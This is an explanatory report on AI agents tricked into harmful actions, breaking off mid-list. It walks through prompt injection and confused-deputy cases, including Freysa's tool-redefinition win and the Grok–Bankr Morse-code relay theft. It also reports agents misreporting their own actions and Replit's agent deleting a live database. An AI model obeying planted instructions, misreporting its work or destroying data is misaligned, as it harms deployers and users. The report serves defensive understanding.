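# Can AI systems be tricked into causing serious harm? The incidents and what they show

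## What it means to trick an AI system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a payment or running a command, and carries them out through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort email, write software and move money. People have tricked agents by lying to them in conversation, or by planting text in a web page, email or file for an agent to read. If the trick works, the agent uses its legitimate access to do something its owner never wanted.

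Many of these tricks exploit a weakness that has been called prompt injection since 2022, and nobody has a complete fix. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026). People also apply the idea of a tricked AI too broadly, to stolen passwords, criminals who use AI as a tool, and agents that made mistakes with no attacker involved. Telling these cases apart starts with understanding how an agent turns text into actions.

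### How text becomes action

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send money by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." In the arrangement it describes, the developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. When the conversation seems to call for an action, the model produces a structured request with the name of a tool and values such as a payee and an amount. Ordinary software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, which the model then uses to produce another request or a final answer.

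The payment software moves the money without any information about why the model sent the request, so a request that a stranger talked the model into looks exactly like one the owner wanted. An authorization check can catch some of the requests the owner didn't want. It is ordinary code outside the model that applies fixed rules to allow or block an action before it runs. Many of the tricks work because that check is missing or too loose.

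A model's input consists of standing instructions from the deployer (the person or company that puts the system into service and decides what it may do), the user's messages, and any web pages or emails the tools have fetched. As Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Developers label the parts, and the labels are meant to show which take priority. The deployer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat fetched material as information rather than instructions. But the labels are themselves part of the same sequence. Under the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool's result even goes back to the model in a message with the role "user", the same role as the person's own messages, though a marker inside the message identifies it as a tool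 result.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many security holes in these applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to SQL injection, an old database flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C expresses concern about this comparison. Programmers can fix SQL injection because a database engine can treat input as data whatever it contains. A language model has no such setting. It predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and any distinction between data and instructions comes only from training.

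Models can mistake tool output for the user's words when it sounds like a user. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Each passage had the same wording under every label, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output. In three of the models they tested, the classifier put the probability that the user was speaking at 79 to 88 percent, so the text's style had more influence than its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks' success rate correlated with this confusion, rising from 2 percent where it was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

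Better label-reading would help, but no label on an email can determine whether an agent should act on a request inside it, because that depends on what the user wanted. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks (2026)* illustrates this with an email that contains a request. An agent asked to summarize the inbox should report the request, while an agent asked to handle whatever a colleague needs should carry out the same request.

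### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose a bakery runs an agent that answers customers, issues refunds and pays suppliers' invoices from the bakery's bank account.

Prompt injection is text that an AI system treats as an instruction although its author has no right to instruct it. The injection is *direct* when the author is the person talking to the system. For example, a bakery customer types a message made to look like a note from the owner approving a large refund, and the bakery's AI agent pays it. The injection is *indirect* when the author hides the text in material that the system reads while working. A stranger might email the bakery an invoice with text, invisible to human readers, that tells the agent to send the payment to the stranger's account. When the owner makes a routine request to pay the week's invoices, the agent follows the hidden text, even though the stranger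 never talked to the agent.

NIST makes the same distinction and adds that the victim of an indirect attack is often the system's user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, however, uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes the refund trick. Figures for prompt injection from different publishers may therefore count different events.

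*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless version of the hidden invoice text. Howard's team made two algebra quizzes that looked the same on the page and asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for worked answers. One file also contained a sixth problem, invisible to a human reader but present in the text that software extracts. Both assistants solved it, even though both had noticed something odd about the document.

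Some lies contain no instruction. If a customer falsely tells the bakery's agent that a cake never arrived, the agent may follow its refund rules perfectly and still pay. *Manipulation*, the wider term that covers both cases, means getting an AI system to act against its deployer, its user or a third party by giving it false or planted content. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly use the methods of con artists. One attack that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025 read like a routine office email about staff changes, and it worked in half of the tests. To stop such a message, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

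OpenAI also compares prompt injection to the scams that people face on the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects this comparison as misleading, and it does fail in one respect. A clerk who falls for a forged letter still knows that it came in the post and not from the manager in person. The measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that models often fail to distinguish between sources in this way.

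The bakery agent was what security engineers have long called a *confused deputy*, a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory and which the user had no permission to change. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the file and destroyed the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted on authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed that users give the compiler a *capability* instead of a file name. A capability is a kind of key that identifies one file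 and carries permission to write to it, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write there.

The bakery agent is in the same position, because it can access the bank account and the stranger cannot. According to David C, engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers have to limit what it can do.

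### "Deceived" without a mind

Talk of deceiving a machine seems to imply that the machine believes things. It need not. In the functional sense, a system is deceived when it acts on a false input and would not have acted that way otherwise. A vending machine that accepts a metal disc as a coin meets the definition, and nobody has to settle whether it has experiences. (Whether the law accepts that a machine can be deceived is a separate question.)

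The clause "would not have acted otherwise" carries the weight, and experimenters can test it. Howard's pair of quizzes is a small example: same page, same request, and the extra answer appeared only when the hidden problem was there. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, do this for incidents from the news. They rebuild the incident offline, build a matched control that lacks only the cause that the report blames, and run current models many times on both. For each model they estimate

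$$\text{effect} = P(\text{harm, cause put in}) - P(\text{harm, cause taken out})$$

Experimenters add or remove the suspected cause and keep everything else the same. If harm is more frequent with the cause than without it, the cause raises the chance of harm for that model.

The running example is an incident at Replit, whose coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. The suspected cause was a test suite that shared the live database, and no lie was involved. In a reconstruction of the incident, current models deleted the live records in about half of the sessions. In the control, where the tests used a temporary database, the models left the records alone in all 15 sessions. The same procedure applies to a deception, with the lie removed in the control.

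Models vary from one run to the next, so we can claim only that the lie made the harmful action more likely. For a single past event, even that is usually an inference. Wang and colleagues cannot see the companies' logs, and they often test different models from the ones that failed.

### Who lies to whom

The bakery helps to separate five situations that news coverage tends to run together.

**A user tricks a company's system.** The customer uses a fake note from the owner, or a false story about the cake, to get the bakery's agent to act against the bakery's interests.

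**A third party plants instructions.** The stranger with the doctored invoice never uses the agent. The user, in this case the owner, triggers the harm by making an ordinary request.

**A user lies to a system in order to misuse it.** For example, a fraudster asks a general-purpose chatbot for convincing fake invoices and says they are for a fraud-awareness class. The chatbot would have refused without the story, so it is deceived in the functional sense. But it is still working for the person who directs it, and the victims are other people. This is *misuse*, the harmful use of an AI system by the person directing it, whether or not that person also lies to it. NIST lists "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions set by a system's owner, as a separate attacker goal.

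**A user misuses a system without lying.** A fraudster asks a chatbot for help, and it complies because its safeguards are weak or absent, not because anyone deceived it.

A **no-attacker failure** is harm that an agent causes by its own mistake, with nobody trying to trick it. For example, an agent might pay an invoice twice, or delete the order book while tidying up files. Replit's agent caused this kind of failure when it deleted a database.

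Sorting these cases is useful because they need different remedies. A filter that looks for planted instructions would not help a bakery whose agent pays a bill twice, because that error involves no planted instructions.

### Five conditions for a documented case

To count as a documented case of an AI system tricked into causing serious harm, an event has to meet five conditions.

1. *The system was in real use.* A deployer had put it to work on real accounts, customers or software. A laboratory copy with invented data does not qualify.
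2. *The AI system chose or issued the harmful action.* Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of publicly disclosed events, keep events in which the agent acted apart from those in which a person acted on its output, and from those in which the AI system was merely the target.
3. *A human's false or planted content was a cause.* This removes no-attacker failures and misuse without a lie.
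4. *A real party suffered harm.* Realised harm is a loss or injury that someone actually bore, as opposed to an attack only shown to be possible. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues record it as a demonstration, because no source documents harm to a customer.
5. *A primary source documents it.* That means a company's postmortem, a vendor's confirmation, a court record or the victim's own account. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources they could find, they had to correct 76, and two contradicted their sources outright. One of those two was a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.

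An event that doesn't meet every condition can still be informative. For example, an attack that lacks only a victim is good evidence of what could happen.

### The AIXBT break-in

AIXBT is a bot that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025, about 55.5 ether, worth roughly $100,000, went from its wallet to a stranger. The bot's account then posted that it "got baited" into sending the money. Someone appeared to have persuaded an AI agent to make the transfer.

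The bot's maintainer, who goes by rxbt, wrote that "This was not a result of agent manipulation." According to the maintainer's statements quoted in Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, an intruder got into the secure dashboard used to control the bot and queued two malicious replies that led to the transfer. The bot's version deserves little weight against this. The bot apparently also gave the loss as 30 ether, and it later stopped mentioning baiting and promised better security after a server move. Agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable, and Replit's agent also misreported what it had done.

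Other sources were slower to drop the first account. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported the denial but, without a technical breakdown, still speculated that the attacker had persuaded the bot through social media posts. An AI-generated explanation in OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) attributes the event to "malfunction or misuse". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* describes the whole event as alleged and lists the supposed attacker's account as the system's deployer.

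If the maintainer's account is right, the agent did act on planted input, which comes close to the functional sense of "deceived". The case is distinctive because the input came through the control panel. Commands from the panel carry the deployer's authority, and every part of the system treats whoever uses it as the deployer. Even a model with perfect judgement about who may give it orders could well have sent the ether. The failure was in the panel's access control. The third condition, false or planted content as a cause, is met only in a sense so broad that it would also count every use of a stolen password as deceiving the computer that accepted it.

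The maintainer had a reason to prefer the break-in explanation. AIXBT's token was down more than 21 percent that day, and a stolen login hurts a product's reputation less than an agent that can be tricked. No public logs are available to settle the question. A break-in is the better reading of the evidence, but it rests largely on the account of the maintainer, whose system lost the money.

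## Talking an agent out of its money: Freysa and Lobstar Wilde

AIXBT probably lost its ether to an intruder rather than a clever message, but two other agents did send cryptocurrency to strangers who had written to them. Freysa was an agent in a public game in November 2024 whose players competed to talk it out of its prize money, and one of them persuaded it to hand the money over. In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, a bot on the social network X, received a request for about $320 and sent tokens with a market value in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the request explains very little of that loss.

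### The Freysa game

Freysa's developers opened the game on 22 November 2024. Players paid to send messages to the agent, which controlled a pool of ether on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. In the prompt, which anyone could read, the developers told the agent that it must never agree to give people money and that this rule could not change. They also gave it one tool for approving a transfer and another for rejecting it. If the agent approved a transfer, the whole pool would go to the player who had sent the message, and the game would end.

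The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) sets out the fees. The first message cost $10, every later message cost 0.78 percent more than the one before, and 70 percent of each fee went into the pool. The pool started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's published code. Each failure therefore made the prize bigger and the next attempt dearer. In dollars, message number *n* cost

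$$10 \times 1.0078^{\,n-1}$$

That gives about $420 for message 482, the last one. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, reports a fee of $444.36, which is close enough because players paid in ether, and its price moves. The $4,500 that The Decoder says fees reached was only the cap, and at this rate of growth players would have needed nearly 800 messages to reach it.

The 482 messages came from 195 people. The winner, who went by p0pular.eth, collected 13.19 ether, then worth about $47,000. BitDegree reports that the transfer out of Freysa's wallet appears in Base's public transaction records.

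### How the winner changed what a tool meant

Persuasion in conversation means changing which action an agent chooses only by talking to it. Several of Freysa's losing players tried this by arguing with the rule. One posed as a security auditor. Another told the agent that paying out would raise it above mere compliance and help build trust with humanity. These players were asking for an exception, but the developers had ruled out exceptions in the prompt.

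The winner didn't ask for one. Willison found what appears to be the winning conversation in the site's source code. The player made the message look like the start of a new session and repeated that the agent's job was to protect the treasury. The player then falsely described the two tools, saying that the approving tool handled money coming in and the rejecting tool handled money going out, and offered to donate $100. Under that description, an agent protecting the treasury should approve the donation. The agent called the approving tool and thanked the player for the generous offer, and the payment software sent the player everything in the treasury.

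A model told "Never give people money" still has to work out which of its available actions would give people money. It does this from text: the names of the tools, the developers' descriptions of them, and whatever else is in the conversation. The winner supplied a competing description, and the model used it. Declaring the rule unchangeable didn't help, because the winner only had to change the model's understanding of what a tool did.

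In the payment software, approval still meant paying out, and nothing checked the model's understanding of the tool against what the tool actually did. Starlog's *Freysa*, a review of the project, describes a design with no human approval and no filter between the model's decision and the transfer. An authorization check would have looked at the payee and the amount, which a player could not have changed by describing the tool differently. Freysa's developers had a good reason to leave out a check that blocked every payout, because nobody could have won with one in place.

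It isn't certain which part of the message got the agent to send the money. Willison and The Block both credit the redefined tool, which is the natural reading, but the player also copied the style of a system notice and told the agent not to refuse, apologize or explain. The log records only one run of the message, with no control. A controlled rerun would be hard because, as SourcePulse notes, the public material doesn't identify the exact model.

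The developers later ran more rounds. Alea Research describes a second AI layer that screens players' messages for manipulation, but doesn't say when the developers added it. It also lists prizes of between $6,842 and $20,843 from four further rounds. In one round, players had to get Freysa to say "I love you." In another, which was supposed to reward the best meme, the winner set off the game's own test routine, which is closer to finding a bug than to persuasion.

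### Why a won game is weak evidence of harm

The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) counts the payout as realised harm to property and calls the transfer "unauthorized". It is hard to see whose authority was missing, since the organisers published the prompt, promised the pool to anyone who could get it out, and charged people to try. They also expected someone to succeed. Starlog quotes their remark that safety developers "are routinely able to break AI system prompts".

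The money was going to the players in any case. Under the rules Starlog describes, a timer would have started after 1,500 attempts. If an hour then passed without a message, the last player would have received 10 percent of the pool and all the players would have shared the rest. The people who lost money on Freysa were the other entrants, who got the chance to win that they had paid for.

Freysa meets four of the five conditions for a documented case. The agent controlled real money, it issued the transfer itself, false content from a player helped cause the transfer, and the published log and the blockchain both record it. It doesn't meet the fifth condition because no one was harmed.

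The game also doesn't give a useful estimate of how often such an attack works. One success in 482 attempts is not a failure rate, because the players sent different messages and the game stopped at the first win. The conditions were also unusual. Players could study the agent's instructions and had a prize worth about a hundred times the final fee of $444, advantages that most thieves lack. But they also had to pay for each attempt, which most thieves don't. Freysa does show that a stranger with no technical access could move real money by misdescribing a tool to a model.

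### Lobstar Wilde and the uncle with tetanus

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a framework for building personal agents, and had its own X account. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash focused more on giving it desires and autonomy than on guardrails. Strangers soon created a memecoin (a token traded mainly as a joke or a bet on popularity) in the bot's name and gave it 5 percent of the supply and a cut of the trading fees.

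In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, who writes online as pashpashpash, describes a habit the bot had developed. It would pick someone begging in its replies, buy a few hundred dollars' worth of its own token, send it to them and post something mocking about them. On 22 February a user called "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The bot bought around $300 worth of its token, then sent David all the tokens it held, about 52 million.

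Published valuations of the tokens differ. ForkLog puts them at about $250,000 when the bot sent them and $440,000 later, after the price rose. The bot's own post also mentioned a quarter of a million dollars. But SolanaFloor gives about $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer, and *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026) describes the bot displaying a transaction worth $441,788. There were too few buyers for anyone to have sold the tokens for either sum. David sold them all within about fifteen minutes and got roughly $40,000, according to blockchain data that Godbole cites. Pash would have faced the same shortage of buyers, so $40,000 is the better estimate of what the bot gave away.

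### A lost memory or a wrong unit

Pash at first suspected prompt injection but concluded that the cause was a memory failure. The bot's previous session had crashed because the name in one of its tool calls exceeded a 200-character limit. From then on, the model provider rejected every request that included the faulty record. OpenClaw normally handles a long conversation by having the model save important facts to disk and then summarize the older messages. Both steps need a working call to the model, so neither could run.

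Pash started a new session and told the bot to catch up by reading its old conversations. The bot resumed its habit of tipping people, but didn't recover the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens. The next time it tipped someone, it checked its balance only after buying tokens for the tip. It saw 52 million tokens, treated them all as the ones it had just bought, and sent them.

An X user quoted by ForkLog suggested that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread the number format and sent 52.439 million. The sizes fit, but if the error was in the outgoing amount, that amount would have matched the wallet's contents only by coincidence. Pash's version explains the match, since the bot sent whatever balance it saw.

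Pash's version also has weaknesses. A $300 purchase should have bought tens of thousands of tokens, so a balance of 52 million should have looked wrong. A misread unit would explain why it didn't, and the misreading and the forgotten holding may both have contributed to the mistake. Pash also writes that the bot's knowledge of the large holding existed only in the old conversation, so it is a little odd that the bot read its old transcripts and still missed it. Perhaps the information was there and the bot didn't pick it up.

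Some people on X thought that Pash had staged the incident. Godbole reports one argument for this, that the recipient sold quickly and moved the proceeds to a second wallet that already held $50,000. This is weak evidence, since plenty of traders have two wallets. The motive is more persuasive. If David was an accomplice, the stunt would have cost nothing. The token rose 32 percent in a day, and the bot collected fees on trading that SolanaFloor reports at some $42 million. By Pash's own account, the bot's wallet ended the day with more than $300,000.

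Blockchain records can show that the tokens moved, but not why. The bot's session logs could be better evidence of the reason, but Pash's post only describes them. The post-mortem includes details such as the text of the error message, and it attributes part of the blame to Pash's own oversight and outdated software. A real mistake seems more likely than a hoax, though Pash, the main witness, profited from the attention.

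### What the story caused and what the bug caused

If the account of the memory failure is right, David's message would have earned him a tip of about $300 without the failure, like the people before him. Had David never written, the bot would still have been tipping beggars while mistaking its whole balance for its latest purchase, and the next one would probably have received everything. So the bug made the gift roughly a thousand times the intended amount, and David's message determined who received it and when.

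Deception played little part even in the $300 tip. Pash calls the story made up, and it sounds that way, but the bot tipped beggars for its own amusement and announced that it would laugh if the uncle died. A true story would probably have received the same tip, so the lie doesn't seem to have deceived the bot even in the functional sense. The false input that mattered was the bot's reading of its own balance, which nobody had planted.

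Wang and colleagues' catalogue similarly classifies the transfer as a mistake with no attacker, but it attributes the mistake to a confusion over units and cites press reports instead of Pash's post-mortem. Current models did not repeat the error in their reconstruction, which therefore tested the units explanation but not the memory failure. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) also calls the event a malfunction, but its AI-generated explanation attributes it to a misreading of David's plea. The bot read the plea correctly, bought about the right amount, and went wrong afterwards. A spending limit enforced in code would have stopped the transfer whichever error was responsible.

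Lobstar Wilde meets three of the five conditions because it was in real use, it issued the transfer, and its developer documented the event. It fails the condition on false content because nearly all of the loss came from a failure that involved no attacker. Whether it meets the condition on harm is arguable. The bot gave up tokens that somebody turned into $40,000, but it had received most of them free, and the publicity brought in more than that. If Pash staged the transfer, there was no loss, and the agent may not have chosen the action.

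Few clear cases of agents being persuaded in conversation are publicly known. Wang and colleagues considered 199 incidents for reconstruction and attributed only one to a person or another agent persuading or pressuring an agent in conversation. Their catalogue starts in January 2025, so it doesn't include Freysa. The count is probably too low, because they gave each incident a single root cause, counted planted instructions separately, and could only find publicly reported events. A customer who gets a $40 refund by lying to a support agent is unlikely to make the news, and the company may never find out.

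## One AI system relaying an order to another: the Grok and Bankr wallet thefts

Freysa and Lobstar Wilde each sent money from a wallet that its own developers had given it. On 4 May 2026, a thief used two AI systems to take cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000 from a wallet. The first was Grok, a chatbot made by xAI that answers in public when people tag it on the social network X. Grok translated a message and posted the translation. The second was an agent run by Bankr, a service that sends and trades cryptocurrency for people who write to it in ordinary English. The agent read Grok's post as a payment order and carried it out. Grok may not have made a mistake, since its translation was correct.

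### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

People can give Bankr orders by tagging its account, Bankrbot, in a post on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, an enthusiastic newsletter article from spring 2025, explains that users reach these wallets through their X login and have no keys or recovery phrases to manage.

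Grok got its wallet through a token launch. On 7 March 2025 a user suggested that Grok come up with a name and ticker symbol for a new token. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr had the token created through Clanker, another bot. Grok's account counted as the creator, so a share of the fees from every later trade in DRB went to Grok's wallet, without xAI having to agree to any of this. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* gives the wallet's early earnings as more than $500,000, and the newsletter reported that they were approaching $1 million by the end of the month.

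Other users soon got Grok to name 16 more tokens, and Bankr's developers stopped their bot from responding to Grok on X. One of the developers, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that Grok "was not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet and protecting its funds."

Coverage from the time doesn't support retellings that add a loss from the same wallet in March 2025 and present the block as the response to it. ForkLog attributes the block to the token launches, and OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), which covers The Block's report among others, found no realised harm. The title is wrong that Grok broke free, since a user proposed the first token and other companies' software created it. But the launches did show, almost fourteen months before the theft, that strangers could influence what Grok posted and that Bankr would act on the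 blockchain in response.

### The theft of 4 May 2026

By then Grok's wallet held billions of DRB tokens, but by default Bankr's agent could do little with them. A Bankr Club Membership removed that limit. The membership is an NFT, a one-off digital item held in a wallet, and it lets Bankr's agent make transfers and swaps from that wallet. Grok's wallet had one by the time the attacker wrote to Grok.

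The attacker tagged Grok in a post that contained Morse code, possibly with other formatting tricks, and asked for a translation. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok's public reply gave the message in plain English and tagged Bankrbot. The message was an order to send 3 billion DRB to the attacker. Bankr's agent treated the order as coming from the holder of Grok's wallet, signed the transfer and broadcast it.

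John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* identifies the transfer in Base's public records and values it at $174,000 at the time. Other estimates range from $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately, and the attacker's X account disappeared within minutes. DRB trades in very small volumes and its price crashed during the sale, so the attacker probably received less than any of these figures.

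The Morse code is the least certain part of the story. The attacker's post is gone, and John writes that nobody captured its exact text. MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026) takes the post's wording from Grok's answers to people who asked about it afterwards, and a chatbot's account of its own past actions is poor evidence. The code may have hidden the order from filters or human readers. It may also have been unnecessary, because the attacker only needed the order to appear under Grok's name.

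Bankr's block on Grok should have prevented this. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the agent had a hardcoded rule to ignore Grok's replies, but the rule was lost when the software was rewritten. The developer now said the rule was meant to stop one language model from passing an injection to another. In 2025, the stated reason was that Grok couldn't look after money. If this was the same block, as it probably was, Bankr had prevented this kind of attack for a slightly different reason and then accidentally allowed it again. A rule for a single account is easy to lose in a rewrite because the rest of the program works without it.

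### Where the accounts conflict

Most outlets report that the attacker began the theft by sending Grok's wallet the membership as a gift. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, MEXC and John all give this account. CryptoSlate instead says the attacker identified a membership already in the wallet, and doesn't explain how it got there. In both versions, the membership arrived before the Morse message. The gift account is better supported, but by less than the number of outlets suggests, because John's version comes from one person's posts on X and the others may have used the same posts. The wallet's public transaction history could settle the question.

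If it was a gift, a stranger expanded the permissions on somebody else's wallet without the holder accepting anything. This is like a bank raising a customer's transfer limit whenever anyone mails the customer a gold card. Most people would notice the card, but nobody was monitoring Grok's wallet on its behalf.

The sources also disagree about how much was recovered. 0xDeployer said 80 percent had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* puts the figure at 80 to 88 percent but says official statements had not fully verified the recovery. On the day of the theft, MEXC reported that everything had been returned to Grok's wallet.

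Part of the gap may come from which DRB price is used to calculate the share returned, since the attacker had already sold the DRB and repaid in ether and USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. Bankr's figure is the most believable because the company would rather have announced a full recovery. By that figure, between $30,000 and $40,000 was still missing.

CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the money as an informal bug bounty, the reward that companies pay people who find security holes. A group called the DRB Task Force described it as theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group said the attacker offered to return 80 percent only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details. Theft seems the right description, because the attacker sold the proceeds and deleted an account, which people who look for bugs in good faith don't usually do.

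### Why Bankr's agent was a confused deputy

Bankr's agent was the confused deputy in this theft because it could sign transfers from Grok's wallet and the attacker could not. If the attacker had sent Bankrbot the same order directly, the agent would have looked for the tokens in the attacker's own wallet. The attacker only needed the order to appear under Grok's name, which happened when Grok posted the translation.

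As far as anyone can tell, Grok translated accurately. Its reply reported an order without giving one, just as a court interpreter who renders a defendant's "I did it" into English hasn't confessed. Bankr's agent treated reporting an order as giving one. Even a reply that looked exactly like a payment order would have been very weak evidence that the wallet's rightful holder wanted to pay, because Grok writes replies at the request of whoever tags it.

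Bankr's explanation shows how the error got into the design. "Whoever controls that account controls the wallet," the team wrote, adding that Bankr neither held the wallet's keys nor had custody of it. 0xDeployer also said that the wallet had no administrator at xAI. The team's statement is reasonable if controlling an account means being able to log in to it, which few people could do. But Bankr's agent also accepted orders posted from the account, and anyone on X could influence what Grok posted, so someone could move the money without the account's password.

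Security researchers expect this kind of failure wherever agents pass work to each other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) works through an example with invoices:

1. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, a job that only requires reading.
2. One of the messages contains text from an outsider that asks for a payment.
3. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction to reading.
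4. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment service recognises an authorised caller and pays.

The payment service correctly identifies who is calling. It would stop the payment if it knew that the user had only asked for a summary, but that information was lost at the third step. Something similar happened between Grok and Bankr. Grok was asked to translate, by someone who had no claim on the wallet. Bankr's agent could have found out both facts, because X shows which post a reply is answering, but it apparently checked only whose account the order came from.

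*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a failure like this depends on the receiving agent treating the request as authorized. Language models are especially prone to this because their training doesn't generally teach them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. The paper discusses systems whose protocols let one agent delegate to another, but Grok and Bankr belonged to different companies and interacted on a public social network, where tagging an agent in a post was enough to give it a task.

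*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every step in a chain of agents carry cryptographic proof tracing its authority back to a person who granted it. Under this rule, the transfer would have failed, because the order traced back through Grok's reply to a stranger with no right to the money. Bankr's agent would also have refused any other payment that Grok's replies ordered, since no person had authorised Grok to spend. That is probably the right result for a wallet that was created because a chatbot suggested a name for a token.

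*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses the Grok theft to illustrate a check on the payment itself, which compares the recipient and the amount with limits registered in advance. The result is the same however the agent was persuaded. Bankr now has limits of this kind, with default caps of $500 per transaction and $500 per day, according to its *Protecting Your Account*. Under those caps, the attacker would have needed at least 300 days to move the same value. The theft went through as a single transfer, so the caps either came later or didn't apply to Grok's wallet.

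Right after the theft, 0xDeployer announced a stronger block on Grok and pointed to three optional controls. Two of them, restrictions on network addresses and on API keys (the passwords that programs use), protect against stolen keys, but no key was stolen in this case. The third lets an account's owner block orders that arrive through replies on X. It would have prevented the theft, but somebody has to turn it on, and it isn't clear who would have done so for Grok.

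### Which system was deceived

Deception in the functional sense requires a false input, but neither the coded message Grok received nor the request to translate it was false. The attacker hid the purpose of the request. Grok might have declined if the purpose had been clear, but no published test compares its responses with the purpose hidden and with it stated. Grok's part also does not fit the definition of prompt injection very well, since anyone on X may ask it for a translation.

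Bankr's team described the event differently, as a prompt injection that "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr," which puts the failure in another company's product. It is more accurate to put the injection one step later, when Bankr's agent treated text as an instruction even though the person behind it had no right to instruct the agent. Grok carried that text as a web page or invoice carries hidden instructions in other attacks. 0xDeployer's admission about the lost block supports this reading and deserves more weight than the team's description because it was embarrassing to make.

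On balance, Bankr's agent was the one deceived. Bankr used the name on a post as a substitute for the account holder's consent, and the attacker obtained a post in Grok's name without that consent. One could object that nothing deceived the agent either, because it followed its rule that posts from an account command that account's wallet. The AIXBT case was similar, since commands from that bot's control panel carried its deployer's authority whoever typed them. But AIXBT's intruder had to break into a panel meant for its maintainer, while anyone could get a reply from Grok.

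It is less clear how much the deception depended on AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that confused deputies also occur in processes without AI agents. A simple program that searched posts for payment commands could have made the same mistake. The choice of model may still have mattered, because Wang and colleagues reproduced the relayed transfer only with an old, small model.

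Grok also posted that it had suffered a prompt injection attack and that agents with wallets "still need tighter safeguards." The recommendation is sensible, but the post is no better as evidence than AIXBT's remark about being baited.

### Who lost the money

It was unclear who owned the wallet, and therefore who the victim of the theft was. xAI operated the account that the wallet belonged to but had no administrator for the wallet. The money had come from fees on other people's trades. Bankr denied having custody but proposed to settle the missing 20 percent with the DRB community, which would be strange if the money clearly belonged to xAI.

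AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists DRB holders among the parties allegedly harmed. The attacker's sale did push down the price of their tokens, but MEXC reports that the price then returned to its usual level, so the lasting damage would have fallen on people who sold during the dip. The database entry also lists both Bankr and the attacker's X account as deployers of the system, but the attacker deployed nothing and had no say in what the agents were allowed to do.

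Someone lost money, even though it is uncertain who owned it. A stranger took the 3 billion tokens in the wallet, and by Bankr's account a fifth of their value had not been returned. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* also counts this as realised harm.

The theft meets all five conditions for a documented case, which neither Freysa nor Lobstar Wilde does:

- Bankr had put its agent to work on real wallets.
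- The agent issued the transfer.
- The attacker planted the order that caused it.
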